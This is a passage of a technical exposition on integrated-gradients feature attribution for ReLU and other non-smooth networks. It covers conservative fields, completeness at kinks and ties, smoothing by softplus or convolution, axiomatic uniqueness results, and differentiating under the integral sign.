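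Integrating D from a fixed starting point to p therefore gives a result that doesn't depend on the path. If the result is F(p) up to a constant, D is a conservative field for F, and F is called path differentiable. Bolte and Pauwels prove that, for a locally Lipschitz F and a locally bounded D with a closed graph and nonempty values, this is equivalent to a chain rule. Along every absolutely continuous path γ,

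d/dt F(γ(t)) = v·γ'(t) for every v in D(γ(t)), for almost every t.

For max(x₁, x₂) on the tied path, γ'(t) = (1, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), so each has a dot product of 1 with γ'(t).

A function is semialgebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph, as they do for any ReLU network. Lewis and Tian prove that, for every semialgebraic conservative field of such a function, the input space can be divided into smooth pieces so that each vector in the field is a Clarke vector plus a vector perpendicular to the piece containing that point. A path that runs along a kink moves within one of these pieces, so the perpendicular parts add nothing to the dot product with the path's direction, while a path that crosses a kink meets it only at isolated values of t, which do not affect the integral.

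Path differentiable functions include all convex and concave functions and all locally Lipschitz semialgebraic ones. The Clarke subdifferential of any path differentiable function is a conservative field. Bolte and Pauwels cite a result that a typical Lipschitz function, in a precise sense, is not path differentiable, although nearly all the Lipschitz functions used in applications are.

### Why completeness survives

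Suppose a program computes F through a finite sequence of locally Lipschitz elementary functions, and the programmed derivative of each function always belongs to a conservative field for that function. Bolte and Pauwels proved that combining these fields by the chain rule gives a conservative field for F. The result covers both forward and reverse mode automatic differentiation.

They add a corollary for the case where the elementary functions and their fields are definable in the same o-minimal structure. This condition excludes functions that oscillate or break infinitely often, and it holds for ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softplus. Under this condition, the field contains only the ordinary gradient, except on finitely many smooth surfaces of dimension at most n − 1.

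The same corollary contains an integration formula. For any points x' and x,

F(x) − F(x') = ∫₀¹ v(t)·(x − x') dt,

where v(t) can be any vector in the field at x' + t(x − x'), as long as the choice is regular enough to integrate. Bolte and Pauwels were interested in training and don't mention IG, but completeness for IG follows directly. Let v(t) be the gradient that the software returns. Writing the product as a sum over inputs and integrating each term separately gives one attribution per input, and the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x').

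The formula only requires the field to be conservative, so completeness doesn't depend on definability. Unlike the theorem of Lerma and Lucas, the formula doesn't require F to be differentiable along the path. Functions with jumps are still not covered, because the elementary functions have to be locally Lipschitz.

The two ReLU versions of max confirm this, since their attributions, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, both equal the output's rise of 1. For the median of three equal inputs, the partial derivatives are all 0, so IG as mathematically defined attributes nothing although the output rises by 1. Software does better here if it computes the median as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ minus the maximum and the minimum, because it never calculates the median's own partial derivatives. If it splits ties evenly, the gradient is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for each input, the same as under the Mertens mechanism. If it picks the first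 tied input for both the maximum and the minimum, the gradient is (−1, 1, 1). Both sets of attributions sum to 1.

Boustany's paper includes a small experiment that in effect tests the chain rule numerically. It multiplies four fixed numbers by t, takes the maximum, and compares its derivative with respect to t under two tie rules, one that assigns the derivative to the first tied value and one that splits it evenly among the tied values. This is the path from a baseline of zero, extended to t below 0 and above 1. For the numbers 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.4, which tie at every t, the derivatives differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, a rounding error. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, they differed only at t = 0, where all four products are 0. The first rule gives 1 there and the second gives 2.5, but the difference doesn't affect the integral because it occurs at a single value of t.

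Completeness holds even if ReLU'(0) is set to an absurd value such as 17. The result is still a conservative field, because the input to ReLU can be 0 and changing at a nonzero rate only at isolated values of t along a path. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ would then have attributions of 17 and −16 on the tied path, which sum to 1 as completeness requires. A rule that gave both tied inputs of max a derivative of 1 would not be conservative, and the attributions would sum to 2.

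Checking only that the attributions sum to the change in output will therefore not reveal a tie. A better test is to compute IG again with the two inputs swapped in the code, or with a different rule for ties.

### A simpler condition for piecewise smooth functions

Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, derives the chain rule without o-minimal structures. The function F must be continuous, and it must be possible to divide the input space into finitely many parts so that, on each part, F agrees with a C1 function defined on the whole space. The parts can have very irregular shapes. The piecewise gradient at a point is the gradient of the C1 function for the part containing that point.

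This gradient depends on how we describe F. If we describe max(x₁, x₂) as x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ elsewhere, the gradient at a tie is (1, 0). If we instead use x₂ on the line x₁ = x₂, it is (0, 1). If we treat that line as a third part with the formula (x₁ + x₂)/2, it is (1/2, 1/2).

Traoré proves that collecting the gradients of all parts that contain or touch a point gives a conservative field, which satisfies the chain rule along every Lipschitz path. An elementary argument shows why. If f is the formula on one part, then by continuity f(γ(t)) = F(γ(t)) at every t where the path γ is in that part or on its edge. Only countably many of these values of t can be isolated from the rest. At any other, f(γ(t)) − F(γ(t)) is 0 at t and at values arbitrarily close to t, so its derivative is 0 if it exists, and it exists for almost every t. Therefore ∇f(γ(t))·γ'(t) equals the rate of change of F(γ(t))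 for almost every t at which the path is in the part or on its edge.

The earlier proof of completeness cut the path at each kink, which worked only for paths that cross kinks. The newer argument also works for paths that run along them. Traoré gives an example that the earlier theory doesn't cover, but notes that the theory already covered ReLU networks. For these networks, the main gain is a condition that is easier to check.

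### How often floating-point arithmetic lands on a kink

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can put a calculation exactly on a kink even when the exact value is only close to it. In the running example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reaches the kink at t = 1/3. The nearest 64-bit floating-point number is slightly below 1/3, but 2t + t still rounds to exactly 1, so the ReLU receives exactly 0.

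Rounding can also move a path off a kink. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) with baseline zero and input (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the sum should be 0 at every t. At t = 1, 64-bit arithmetic gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the software treats the ReLU as active and returns the gradient (1, 1, −1) instead of (0, 0, 0).

In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) measured how often the value chosen for ReLU'(0) changes the gradient in training. They drew random weights and compared the gradients under ReLU'(0) = 0 and ReLU'(0) = 1. The choice changed the gradient for every draw at 16-bit precision, for 40% of draws at 32 bits and for none at 64 bits. These figures overstate how often a single calculation hits a kink, because a draw counts as affected if the gradient changes anywhere in the dataset.

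A ReLU can also receive exactly 0 without any rounding. Bolte and Pauwels sampled small networks with random weights and no biases, and found that some architectures often compute ReLU(0). This happens when every unit in a layer is off and the next layer receives only zeros. Each unit is off with probability 1/2, so with three units per layer and ten layers, the chance of this happening is 1 − (7/8)⁹, or about 70%. With ten units per layer, it is below 1%. These zeros don't affect IG, because the layer that is off stays off under small changes to the input. The output is therefore locally constant, and its gradient is 0 under any convention for ReLU′(0).

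For networks with a separate bias for every unit, Lee and colleagues bound the share of weight settings at which the network has a kink in its weights. The bound is the number of kinks in all the activation functions divided by the number of values a weight can take. A network with a million ReLUs and 32-bit weights has a kink at no more than about 0.02% of settings. This share counts every setting equally, but trained weights are not a random sample. Lee and colleagues also show that some restriction like the separate biases is necessary. They construct a formula for a straight line by adding up one copy of the ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) trick for each number a computer can represent, and automatic differentiation returns the wrong derivative at every one of those numbers.

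Max-pooling produces more ties. Boustany compared the first-position rule with an even split on VGG11, an image network, using 1,000 random draws of weights and the CIFAR10 dataset of small photographs. The two rules gave results that differed by more than ordinary numerical noise on all batches of images at 16 bits, 47% at 32 bits and none at 64 bits.

Identical patches of an image tie at any precision, including 64-bit. The 64-bit experiment could not detect these ties because it measured gradients with respect to the weights. The patches share the same weights and contain the same pixel values, so the weight gradient is the same whichever patch receives the gradient. But the choice of patch does change which pixels receive attribution in IG. Similarly, in the experiment with four values of 1.4, the two rules agree on the derivative with respect to t, but one assigns the whole attribution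 to the first number and the other divides it equally among the four.

The convention has little effect on training. Boustany found no effect on accuracy from realistic tie rules, and reports that a 2023 erratum by Bertoin and colleagues greatly reduced their original estimate of the effect of ReLU'(0). The convention can matter more for attribution, which explains a single input instead of averaging over many examples and steps as training does. If a tie holds along the whole path for that input, the convention can determine which feature gets all the credit.

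## Carrying the theory from smooth networks to ReLU networks

Several theorems about IG cover only analytic or C1 functions, which excludes networks with ReLU or max-pooling. These theorems can be extended either by replacing the network with increasingly close smooth approximations, or by choosing axioms that determine a ReLU network's attributions by comparing it with smooth functions. Both methods work when the path only crosses kinks, but neither determines the attributions when the path runs along one.

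### Replacing each ReLU with softplus

Softplus with sharpness β, s_β(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, lies slightly above ReLU everywhere. For z ≥ 0, the gap is ln(1 + e^(βz))/β − z, which simplifies to ln(1 + e^(−βz))/β. For z < 0, ReLU is 0 and the gap is s_β(z) itself. One formula covers both cases:

s_β(z) − ReLU(z) = ln(1 + e^(−β|z|))/β.

The gap is largest at the kink, where it equals ln 2/β, or about 0.693/β.

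Let F_β be the network F with every ReLU replaced by softplus. Each replacement introduces an error of at most ln 2/β, which then passes through the later layers. Softplus doesn't enlarge an error in its input, because its slope is below 1, but the layers in between can multiply the error by up to their Lipschitz constants. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use these facts to prove that F_β converges uniformly to F, meaning that the largest error over a bounded set of inputs tends to 0 as β grows. The resulting error bound can still be large for a deep network. With ten ReLU layers, and weighted sums between them that can each double an error, it is 1,023 × ln 2/β, or about 709/β.

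### Convergence of the gradients

Uniform convergence of the outputs doesn't guarantee that IG attributions converge to those of the limit function, because IG depends on partial derivatives. For example, the absolute value of sin(k(x₁ − x₂))/k is at most 1/k, so the function converges uniformly to 0 as k grows. But on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ − x₂ is 0, its partial derivatives are 1 and −1. Its attributions are therefore 1 and −1 for every k, while those of the limit function are both 0.

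Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore prove a separate theorem about gradients. A network F made of analytic and ReLU layers is differentiable on an open set whose complement has measure zero. They show that, on a bounded box of inputs, there is such a set U with ∇F_β(p) also tending to ∇F(p) at every point p in U as β grows. Near each of these points, F equals an analytic function.

As a corollary, the IG attributions of F_β tend to those of F if x' + t(x − x') lies in U for almost every t between 0 and 1.

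The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Let h be the input to some ReLU, as a function of the network's input. The chain rule multiplies the gradient of h by the slope of the ReLU or, in the smoothed network, by the slope of softplus. There are four cases.

- If h is positive at p, the slope of softplus tends to 1, which is also the slope of ReLU.
- If h is negative at p, both slopes are 0 in the limit.
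- If h is 0 everywhere near p, the slope of softplus may tend to some other number, but the gradient of the smoothed h tends to 0, so the product does too. This happens in ReLU(ReLU(z)) when z is negative. The outer softplus has a slope that tends to 1/2, and the inner one has a slope that tends to 0.
- If h is 0 at p but not everywhere near p, the proof leaves p out of U. Near p, h equals an analytic function that isn't identically 0, and the zeros of such a function have measure zero.

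The corollary also requires the gradients to stay bounded. By the chain rule, ∇F_β is a product of softplus slopes, which are below 1, and derivatives of the analytic layers, which are bounded on a bounded set. A single constant therefore bounds the gradients for all large β. This completes the proof because, by the dominated convergence theorem, if functions of t converge for almost every t and one constant bounds them all, their integrals converge to the integral of the limit.

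The conclusion can fail without a common bound. For example, the steep sigmoid used earlier to divide a jump has a slope that tends to 0 at almost every t, but its attributions don't tend to 0.

### The running example

For the running example, F_β(x₁, x₂) = s_β(2x₁ + x₂ − 1). On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the input to softplus rises from −1 to 2, so the output changes by s_β(2) − s_β(−1). Integrated gradients attributes two thirds of this change to x₁ and one third to x₂.

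| Activation | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.209 | 0.605 | 1.814 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 1.332 | 0.666 | 1.999 |
| ReLU | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

The error shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−β)/β because both ends of the path are well away from the kink. It shrinks more slowly if one end is on the kink. For example, with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), the attributions at β = 5 sum to 1.861 instead of 2.

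The corollary needs a stronger condition on the path than the existence of IG. For example, IG exists for the median of three inputs on the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and it gives every input 0. But each smoothed network is analytic, so its attributions sum to its change in output. Since that change tends to 1, the attributions can't all tend to 0.

### On a tie, the limit depends on the code

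The corollary doesn't cover max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but the limit is easy to calculate. If the code computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the smoothed function is s_β(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. The softplus input is 0 at every t, so its slope there is σ(0) = 1/2 for every β. The attributions are therefore 1/2 and 1/2, the same as under the Mertens value.

Now put a second ReLU around the first, to get ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂. This is still max(x₁, x₂), because the inner ReLU never outputs a negative number. After smoothing, though, the second layer has an effect:

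1. The inner softplus receives 0. Its slope is 1/2 and its output is ln 2/β.
2. The outer softplus receives ln 2/β. Its slope is σ(β × ln 2/β) = σ(ln 2) = 2/3.
3. The slope of the two together is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The partial derivatives are 1/3 in x₁ and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 in x₂.

The attributions are 1/3 and 2/3 for every β, and therefore also in the limit. Increasing β doesn't change them, because the outer softplus gets sharper at the same rate as the error in its input shrinks.

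Adding more redundant ReLUs moves the limit further. With n ReLUs in a row, the slopes are 1/2, 2/3, and so on up to n/(n + 1), and the attribution of x₁ is their product, 1/(n + 1). Rescaling also changes the limit. For any positive c, ReLU(c × ReLU(z))/c equals ReLU(z), but smoothing both ReLUs in the first expression gives x₁ an attribution between 1/4 and 1/2 that depends on c.

The choice of smooth function also affects the attributions. A sharpened SiLU, zσ(βz), also approaches ReLU as β grows. At z = 0 it has slope 1/2 and outputs exactly 0, so two in a row have a combined slope of 1/4, and the attributions are 1/4 and 3/4. So at a tie, replacing the activation functions with smooth ones is as arbitrary as following the conventions of automatic differentiation.

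When the path only crosses kinks, a redundant ReLU changes the attributions at a fixed β but not the limit. In the running example with β = 1, it lowers the attributions from 1.209 and 0.605 to 0.918 and 0.459.

### Smoothing the function instead of its parts

Convolution avoids the dependence on code. It replaces F(x) with an average of F over nearby points,

F_h(x) = E[F(x + hZ)],

where Z is a random vector with a smooth density, called the kernel, and h sets how far the average reaches. Only the values of F enter the formula, so two programs that compute the same function have the same F_h. In what follows, Z is a list of independent standard normal numbers.

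For this kernel, integration by parts gives

∇F_h(p) = E[(F(p + hZ) − F(p))Z]/h.

If F is differentiable at p, then F(p + hZ) − F(p) is close to h∇F(p)·Z for small h, so ∇F_h(p) tends to E[(∇F(p)·Z)Z] = ∇F(p) as h → 0. If F is also Lipschitz with constant K, then ‖∇F_h‖ ≤ K, and dominated convergence applies as before. The attributions of F_h therefore tend to those of F whenever F is Lipschitz and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

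These are the conditions in Lerma and Lucas's gradient theorem, and the argument gives another proof of it. Each F_h is smooth, so it satisfies completeness. As h shrinks, the sum of the attributions and the change in output both converge to their values for F, so F satisfies completeness too.

In the running example, h = 0.5 gives attributions of 1.269 and 0.634. For max(x₁, x₂) on the tied path, the noise makes x₁ the larger input half the time, so the attributions are both 1/2 regardless of how the code computes the maximum.

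The kernel can still affect the result where three or more pieces meet, as the choice of random displacements did in the Mertens mechanism. For max(x₁, x₂, x₃) on the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), doubling the noise in x₃ raises its attribution from 1/3 to about 0.40. Changing the units of x₃ has a similar effect unless the noise is rescaled to match.

Convolution also takes more computation, because estimating the attributions of F_h means averaging IG over many randomly shifted paths, as with the Mertens value. A softplus network needs only one run of IG.

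### Bounds that don't survive the limit

As the approximation gets closer, its gradient changes more abruptly. In the running example, ∇F_β has Lipschitz constant 5β/4, where 5 is the squared length of the weight vector (2, 1) and β/4 is the peak curvature of softplus. Raising β from 5 to 50 reduces the largest error in the output from 0.139 to 0.0139 but raises the Lipschitz constant from 6.25 to 62.5. With convolution, the gradient's Lipschitz constant is about 0.89/h in this example, and at most about 0.80K/h for any F with Lipschitz constant K.

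A theorem about smooth functions can therefore carry over to ReLU networks if its constants depend only on the function's values and first derivatives. A bound that contains the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, such as the stability bound of Myana and colleagues, tends to infinity along with that constant.

The same problem affects a theorem in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025). The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy, and whose attributions change by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in the model's output. For a C2 function, the attributions of such a method are approximated by the gradient at a chosen point times x − x'. The error is at most a constant times M, the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives.

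Taimeskhanov and Garreau write that the theorem extends to ReLU networks by convolution. The attributions may converge, but M grows in proportion to 1/h, so the bound doesn't limit the difference for the ReLU network itself. In the running example, the gradient at the input times the distance moved gives 2 and 1, while IG gives 4/3 and 2/3, and smoothing doesn't close this gap.

### A uniqueness claim that did not follow

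The other way to extend the theory to ReLU networks is through the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They gave no proof and relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004.

Friedman's theorem on cost sharing assumes that the cost function is C1, equals 0 when all demands are 0, and never falls when a demand rises. It also assumes that the baseline is 0 and that nobody pays a negative share. Under these assumptions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no input reverses direction along it.

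*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that these assumptions don't suit neural networks. A network's output can fall when an input rises, its attributions can be negative, and the function it computes may not be C1. The paper also gives an example that contradicts the 2017 claim if "path methods" means averages of monotone path methods, as it does in Friedman's theorem.

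The counterexample uses F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0). F stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 as x₁ increases on the second, and returns to 0 as x₂ decreases on the third, so the attributions are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. This path method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone path methods can produce a negative attribution here, because F never decreases when either input rises.

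The claim fails because none of the four axioms excludes paths with detours, which Friedman's ban on negative shares had excluded. Lack of smoothness isn't the cause, since x₁x₂ is a polynomial.

Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average of path methods when paths can take detours. Any such result would have to limit the length of the paths, because an average over longer and longer paths may not converge. For example, for the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), circling the unit square n times before taking the straight path changes the attributions from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/2 + n and 1/2 − n.

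### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if F is non-decreasing along every monotone path from the baseline to the input. They prove that, for C1 networks, a method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods.

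The proof turns the network into a cost function, as in the earlier extension of Haimanko's theorem to networks. It adds a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, which is possible because a C1 function has bounded slopes on the box between the baseline and the input. Non-decreasing positivity then rules out negative attributions for the sum, so Friedman's theorem applies to it. Finally, the proof subtracts the linear function's attributions, which the dummy and completeness axioms determine.

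The next theorem extends the result to networks made of analytic layers and max functions, which include ReLU networks. It assumes that the method gives an attribution for the network and input, and that almost every path in the average meets the non-smooth points only in a set of measure zero. Under these assumptions, the method must use the same average of paths as it does for C1 functions. IG uses only the straight path, so the second assumption means that this path doesn't run along a kink.

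The proof bounds each attribution above and below using smoother functions. In the running example, the slope in x₁ is 0 before t = 1/3 and 2 afterwards. Consider a C1 function whose slope in x₁ rises steadily from 0 at t = 1/3 to 2 at t = 1/3 + δ. Its slope never exceeds the network's, so the network minus this function never decreases in x₁. By linearity and non-decreasing positivity, the attribution to x₁ in the network is at least its attribution in the C1 function, which is 4/3 − δ. A function whose slope rises δ earlier gives an upper bound of 4/3 + δ. Both bounds approach 4/3 as δ shrinks to 0, so the attribution must be 4/3.

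This argument doesn't require attributions to converge when models do, because the bounds come from comparing slopes. But the upper and lower bounds differ when the path runs along a tie. For max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope in x₁ is 0 on one side of the path and 1 on the other, so the comparison shows only that the attribution of x₁ is between 0 and 1.

### Theorems that single out IG

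Many methods are averages of monotone path methods, including Shapley-Shubik. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list further axioms that leave only IG.

| Axioms | Analytic functions | Networks with ReLU or max |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Averages of monotone path methods | The same averages, if almost every path meets the non-smooth points in a null set |
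| Symmetry and affine scale invariance, among monotone path methods | IG | IG, where it exists |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | IG | IG, where it exists |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | IG | IG, where it exists, with a reworded axiom or with non-decreasing positivity added |
| Linearity, a rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | IG | Only through the softplus limit |

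Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units or zero point doesn't change the attributions. Temperature, for instance, should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of movement, which are the attributions divided by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. If the slope of F in input i never exceeds the slope of G in input j, then the attribution per unit of input i in F must not exceed that of input j in G. At a kink there may be no slope to compare, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reword the condition using small finite steps. At each point p, they require

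[F(p + zeᵢ) − F(p)]/z ≤ [G(p + zeⱼ) − G(p)]/z

for every nonzero z close enough to 0, where p + zeᵢ is the point p with z added to input i. Both sides exist even at a kink. Taking one of the two functions to be 0 gives non-decreasing positivity, which is why the reworded axiom doesn't need it as a separate assumption.

The reworded axiom implies the original one for analytic functions, but the proof takes an extra step, though they write that the implication is immediate. For example, the slope of x₁x₂ in x₁ and the slope of x₂²/2 in x₂ both equal x₂, so the original axiom applies. For a step of size z, the finite-step ratios are x₂ and x₂ + z/2, so the inequality in the reworded axiom fails when z is negative. Adding a small multiple of x₂ to the second function restores the inequality for small steps, and letting that multiple shrink to 0 gives the original axiom.

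The theorem in the last row of the table has a larger gap. It starts from the fact that IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with baseline (0, 0), x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101, whereas Shapley-Shubik gives each input half. To extend this to other analytic functions, the theorem requires the attributions of a function's Taylor polynomials, centred on the baseline, to converge to those of the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn incorrectly state that these polynomials converge throughout the box for every analytic function.

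The smoothed running example shows the problem. The input to softplus is −1 at the baseline, and the Taylor series of s_β around −1 converges only within a distance of √(1 + π²/β²). The path ends at a distance of 3, so the series diverges there once β exceeds about 1.11. The axiom would work if it instead used polynomials whose values and slopes converge to those of F. Such polynomials exist for every C1 function on a box.

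### Attribution without derivatives

Taimeskhanov and Garreau avoid the smoothness problem by building attributions from a model's values instead of its slopes. They start with indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. The user decides how much credit each input gets for each box, by choosing a measure μⱼ for input j that assigns a number to every box. This measure can depend on the input being explained. A continuous function is a limit of sums of indicator functions, so linearity and continuity extend the choice to

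attribution of input j = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ(y).

The function f only has to be continuous. The attribution method must also be continuous, meaning that if models converge uniformly, their attributions converge too. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, every linear method on continuous functions that meets this requirement has the integral form.

For a ReLU network, the integral becomes a sum over linear pieces. If all the measures are non-negative, each piece contributes its measure times the network's output formula for that piece, evaluated at the piece's centre of mass. Partial dependence is one choice of measure, which fixes xⱼ and averages the output over all values of the other inputs between 0 and 1. In the running example at (1, 1), the measure for x₁ covers the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The ReLU is on throughout this segment, and the centre of mass is (1, 1/2), so the attribution of x₁ is 2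 + 1/2 − 1 = 3/2. The attribution of x₂ is 1. The attributions sum to 5/2 rather than 2, so partial dependence violates completeness.

A deep network can have too many pieces to list. For large models, the software by Taimeskhanov and Garreau estimates the integral by random sampling.

IG doesn't fit the framework, because the functions sin(k(x₁ − x₂))/k converge uniformly to 0 while their attributions on the tied path stay at 1 and −1. Shapley-Shubik does fit, because it uses only the model's values at the corners of the box between the baseline and the input. It also satisfies completeness, and for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1) it gives 1/2 and 1/2 without any derivatives. However, with n inputs it needs the model's values at 2ⁿ corners.

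## Differentiating under the integral sign

Several uses of IG require differentiating an integral, for example to find how fast an attribution changes with the input. Software usually differentiates the integrand at each t and integrates the results. This is correct for networks with smooth activation functions, but it can give wrong answers for ReLU networks, even when the attributions are right.

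### The Leibniz rule

Let q(t, y) depend on the path parameter t and on some other number y, such as one of the network's inputs. The Leibniz rule allows the derivative to move inside the integral:

d/dy ∫₀¹ q(t, y) dt = ∫₀¹ ∂q/∂y (t, y) dt.

The classical version requires q and ∂q/∂y to be continuous in t and y together. The Lebesgue version asks for less. For y in some interval, it requires the following:

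- The integral of q over t exists and is finite for every y.
- For almost every t, q(t, y) is an absolutely continuous function of y.
- The size of ∂q/∂y never exceeds a bound B(t) that doesn't depend on y and has a finite integral. This condition is called domination.

The rule then holds for almost every y in the interval. It also holds at any particular y where ∂q/∂y exists for almost every t. The last two conditions together mean that q(t, y) changes by at most B(t) times the change in y, so the difference quotients are bounded by B(t). The dominated convergence theorem then lets us move the limit inside the integral.

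Absolute continuity rules out jumps, which can make the rule fail. For example, let q(t, y) be 1 if t < y and 0 otherwise. For y between 0 and 1, the integral of q over t from 0 to 1 is y, so its derivative with respect to y is 1. But ∂q/∂y is 0 at every t except t = y, so the right-hand side of the rule is 0.

Domination rules out changes that are concentrated in an ever narrower range of t. For example, let q(t, y) = ty³/(t² + y²)², with q(0, 0) = 0. For each fixed t, this is a smooth function of y whose derivative at y = 0 is 0. But its integral over t is y/(2(1 + y²)), whose derivative at y = 0 is 1/2. The steepest slope in y is proportional to 1/t, which has an infinite integral, so no suitable B(t) exists.

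The limits of integration must also stay fixed. If the lower limit a(y) moves with y, the derivative has an extra term, −q(a(y), y) × a'(y), for the strip that the integral gains or loses at that end. A moving upper limit adds a similar term with a plus sign.

### A potential for the attributions

The rule makes it possible to write all the attributions as derivatives of a single function, called a potential:

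P(x) = ∫₀¹ [F(x' + t(x − x')) − F(x')]/t dt.

When xᵢ rises by a small amount, the point at path parameter t moves by only t times that amount. Differentiating F therefore produces a factor t, which cancels the t in the denominator. The derivative of the integrand is the i-th partial derivative of F on the path, so

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂P/∂xᵢ (x).

ReLU networks meet the conditions of the Lebesgue version. If F has Lipschitz constant K, so does the integrand as a function of x, because the factor t cancels again. We can therefore use the bound B(t) = K for every t. The only other requirement is that F be differentiable at almost every point of the path, as in Lerma and Lucas's gradient theorem.

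In the running example, write s = 2x₁ + x₂, so that F = ReLU(s − 1). With baseline (0, 0), the ReLU switches on at t = 1/s, and for s > 1

P = ∫ (ts − 1)/t dt from 1/s to 1 = s − 1 − ln s.

Its partial derivatives are 2(1 − 1/s) and 1 − 1/s. The attributions are therefore

IG₁ = 2x₁(1 − 1/s) and IG₂ = x₂(1 − 1/s),

which gives 4/3 and 2/3 at (1, 1), as before. For s ≤ 1 the potential is 0. Its slope in s is 0 on both sides of s = 1, so P is C1 although F has a kink there.

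The idea of a potential comes from game theory, where it solves a problem Hart (1990) describes in *Advances in Value Theory*. Economists have long favoured paying people their marginal contributions, meaning what the group would lose without them, but these payments generally don't add up to what the group earns. In a glove market with one left and one right glove, for example, each owner's marginal contribution is the value of the whole pair.

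Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, assign a number P to every game and define a player's marginal contribution as the amount P falls when that player is removed. They require these contributions to add up to the group's earnings. Only one function P meets this requirement, up to an added constant, and the resulting payments are the Shapley value. In the glove game, each person alone earns nothing and has P = 0. If the pair earns 1, then (P − 0) + (P − 0) = 1, so P = 1/2 and each person gets 1/2.

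*Potentials and Weighted Values of Non-Atomic Games* (Hart and Monderer, 1997) extends this to games with a continuum of players. On suitable spaces of differentiable games, there is again a unique potential, which generates the Aumann-Shapley value, the rule behind the IG formula.

The formula for P follows from the same requirement. For a network, it becomes

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂P/∂xᵢ = F(x) − F(x').

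The left-hand side is the rate at which P grows as x moves directly away from the baseline. Let p(u) = P(x' + u(x − x')). The requirement at the point x' + u(x − x') is then u × p'(u) = F(x' + u(x − x')) − F(x'). If P is 0 at the baseline and continuous there, dividing by u and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the formula.

This requirement is completeness, and it holds wherever P is differentiable and F is continuous at x, even if F jumps earlier on the path. For example, the JumpReLU function from earlier outputs s if s > 1 and 0 otherwise. Its potential is s − 1 for s > 1, with partial derivatives 2 and 1, so the attributions at (1, 1) are 2 and 1, which sum to the full output change of 3. The steep-sigmoid method gave the same result, while ordinary IG gave 4/3 and 2/3. Ordinary IG differs because it moves the derivative inside the integral, which isn't valid here because the integrand of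 P jumps as x changes.

The potential P does not determine the attributions at a tie. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and non-negative inputs, P equals max(x₁, x₂), which has no partial derivatives at (1, 1).

### How an attribution changes with the input

Finding the rate at which IGᵢ changes with xⱼ means differentiating F a second time. If F is C2, the classical Leibniz rule gives, for i ≠ j,

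∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ t × ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x' + t(x − x')) dt.

When i = j, the product rule adds the average slope, ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt, because xᵢ also appears in the factor in front of the integral. We can check the result using completeness, which implies that the derivatives of all the attributions with respect to xⱼ sum to ∂F/∂xⱼ at x.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use this formula to measure interactions between inputs. In the appendix, they correctly list continuous first and second derivatives as premises, and note that sigmoid, softplus and GELU networks meet them. The attributions of a differentiable model are not always differentiable, although they claim this in the main text. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂)² is C1, but with baseline (0, 0) its attribution to x₁ is x₁ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has a kink at (1, 1).

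By the Lebesgue version of the rule for differentiating under the integral sign, it's enough for the gradient to be Lipschitz and differentiable at almost every point of the path, which is weaker than C2. The formula therefore holds for ELU with α = 1 as long as the path crosses the points where the second derivative jumps without staying on them.

ReLU fails even when the path only crosses kinks. In the running example at (1, 1), differentiating IG₁ = 2x₁(1 − 1/s) and IG₂ = x₂(1 − 1/s) with respect to x₁ gives

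∂IG₁/∂x₁ = 2(1 − 1/s) + 4x₁/s² = 4/3 + 4/9 = 16/9,

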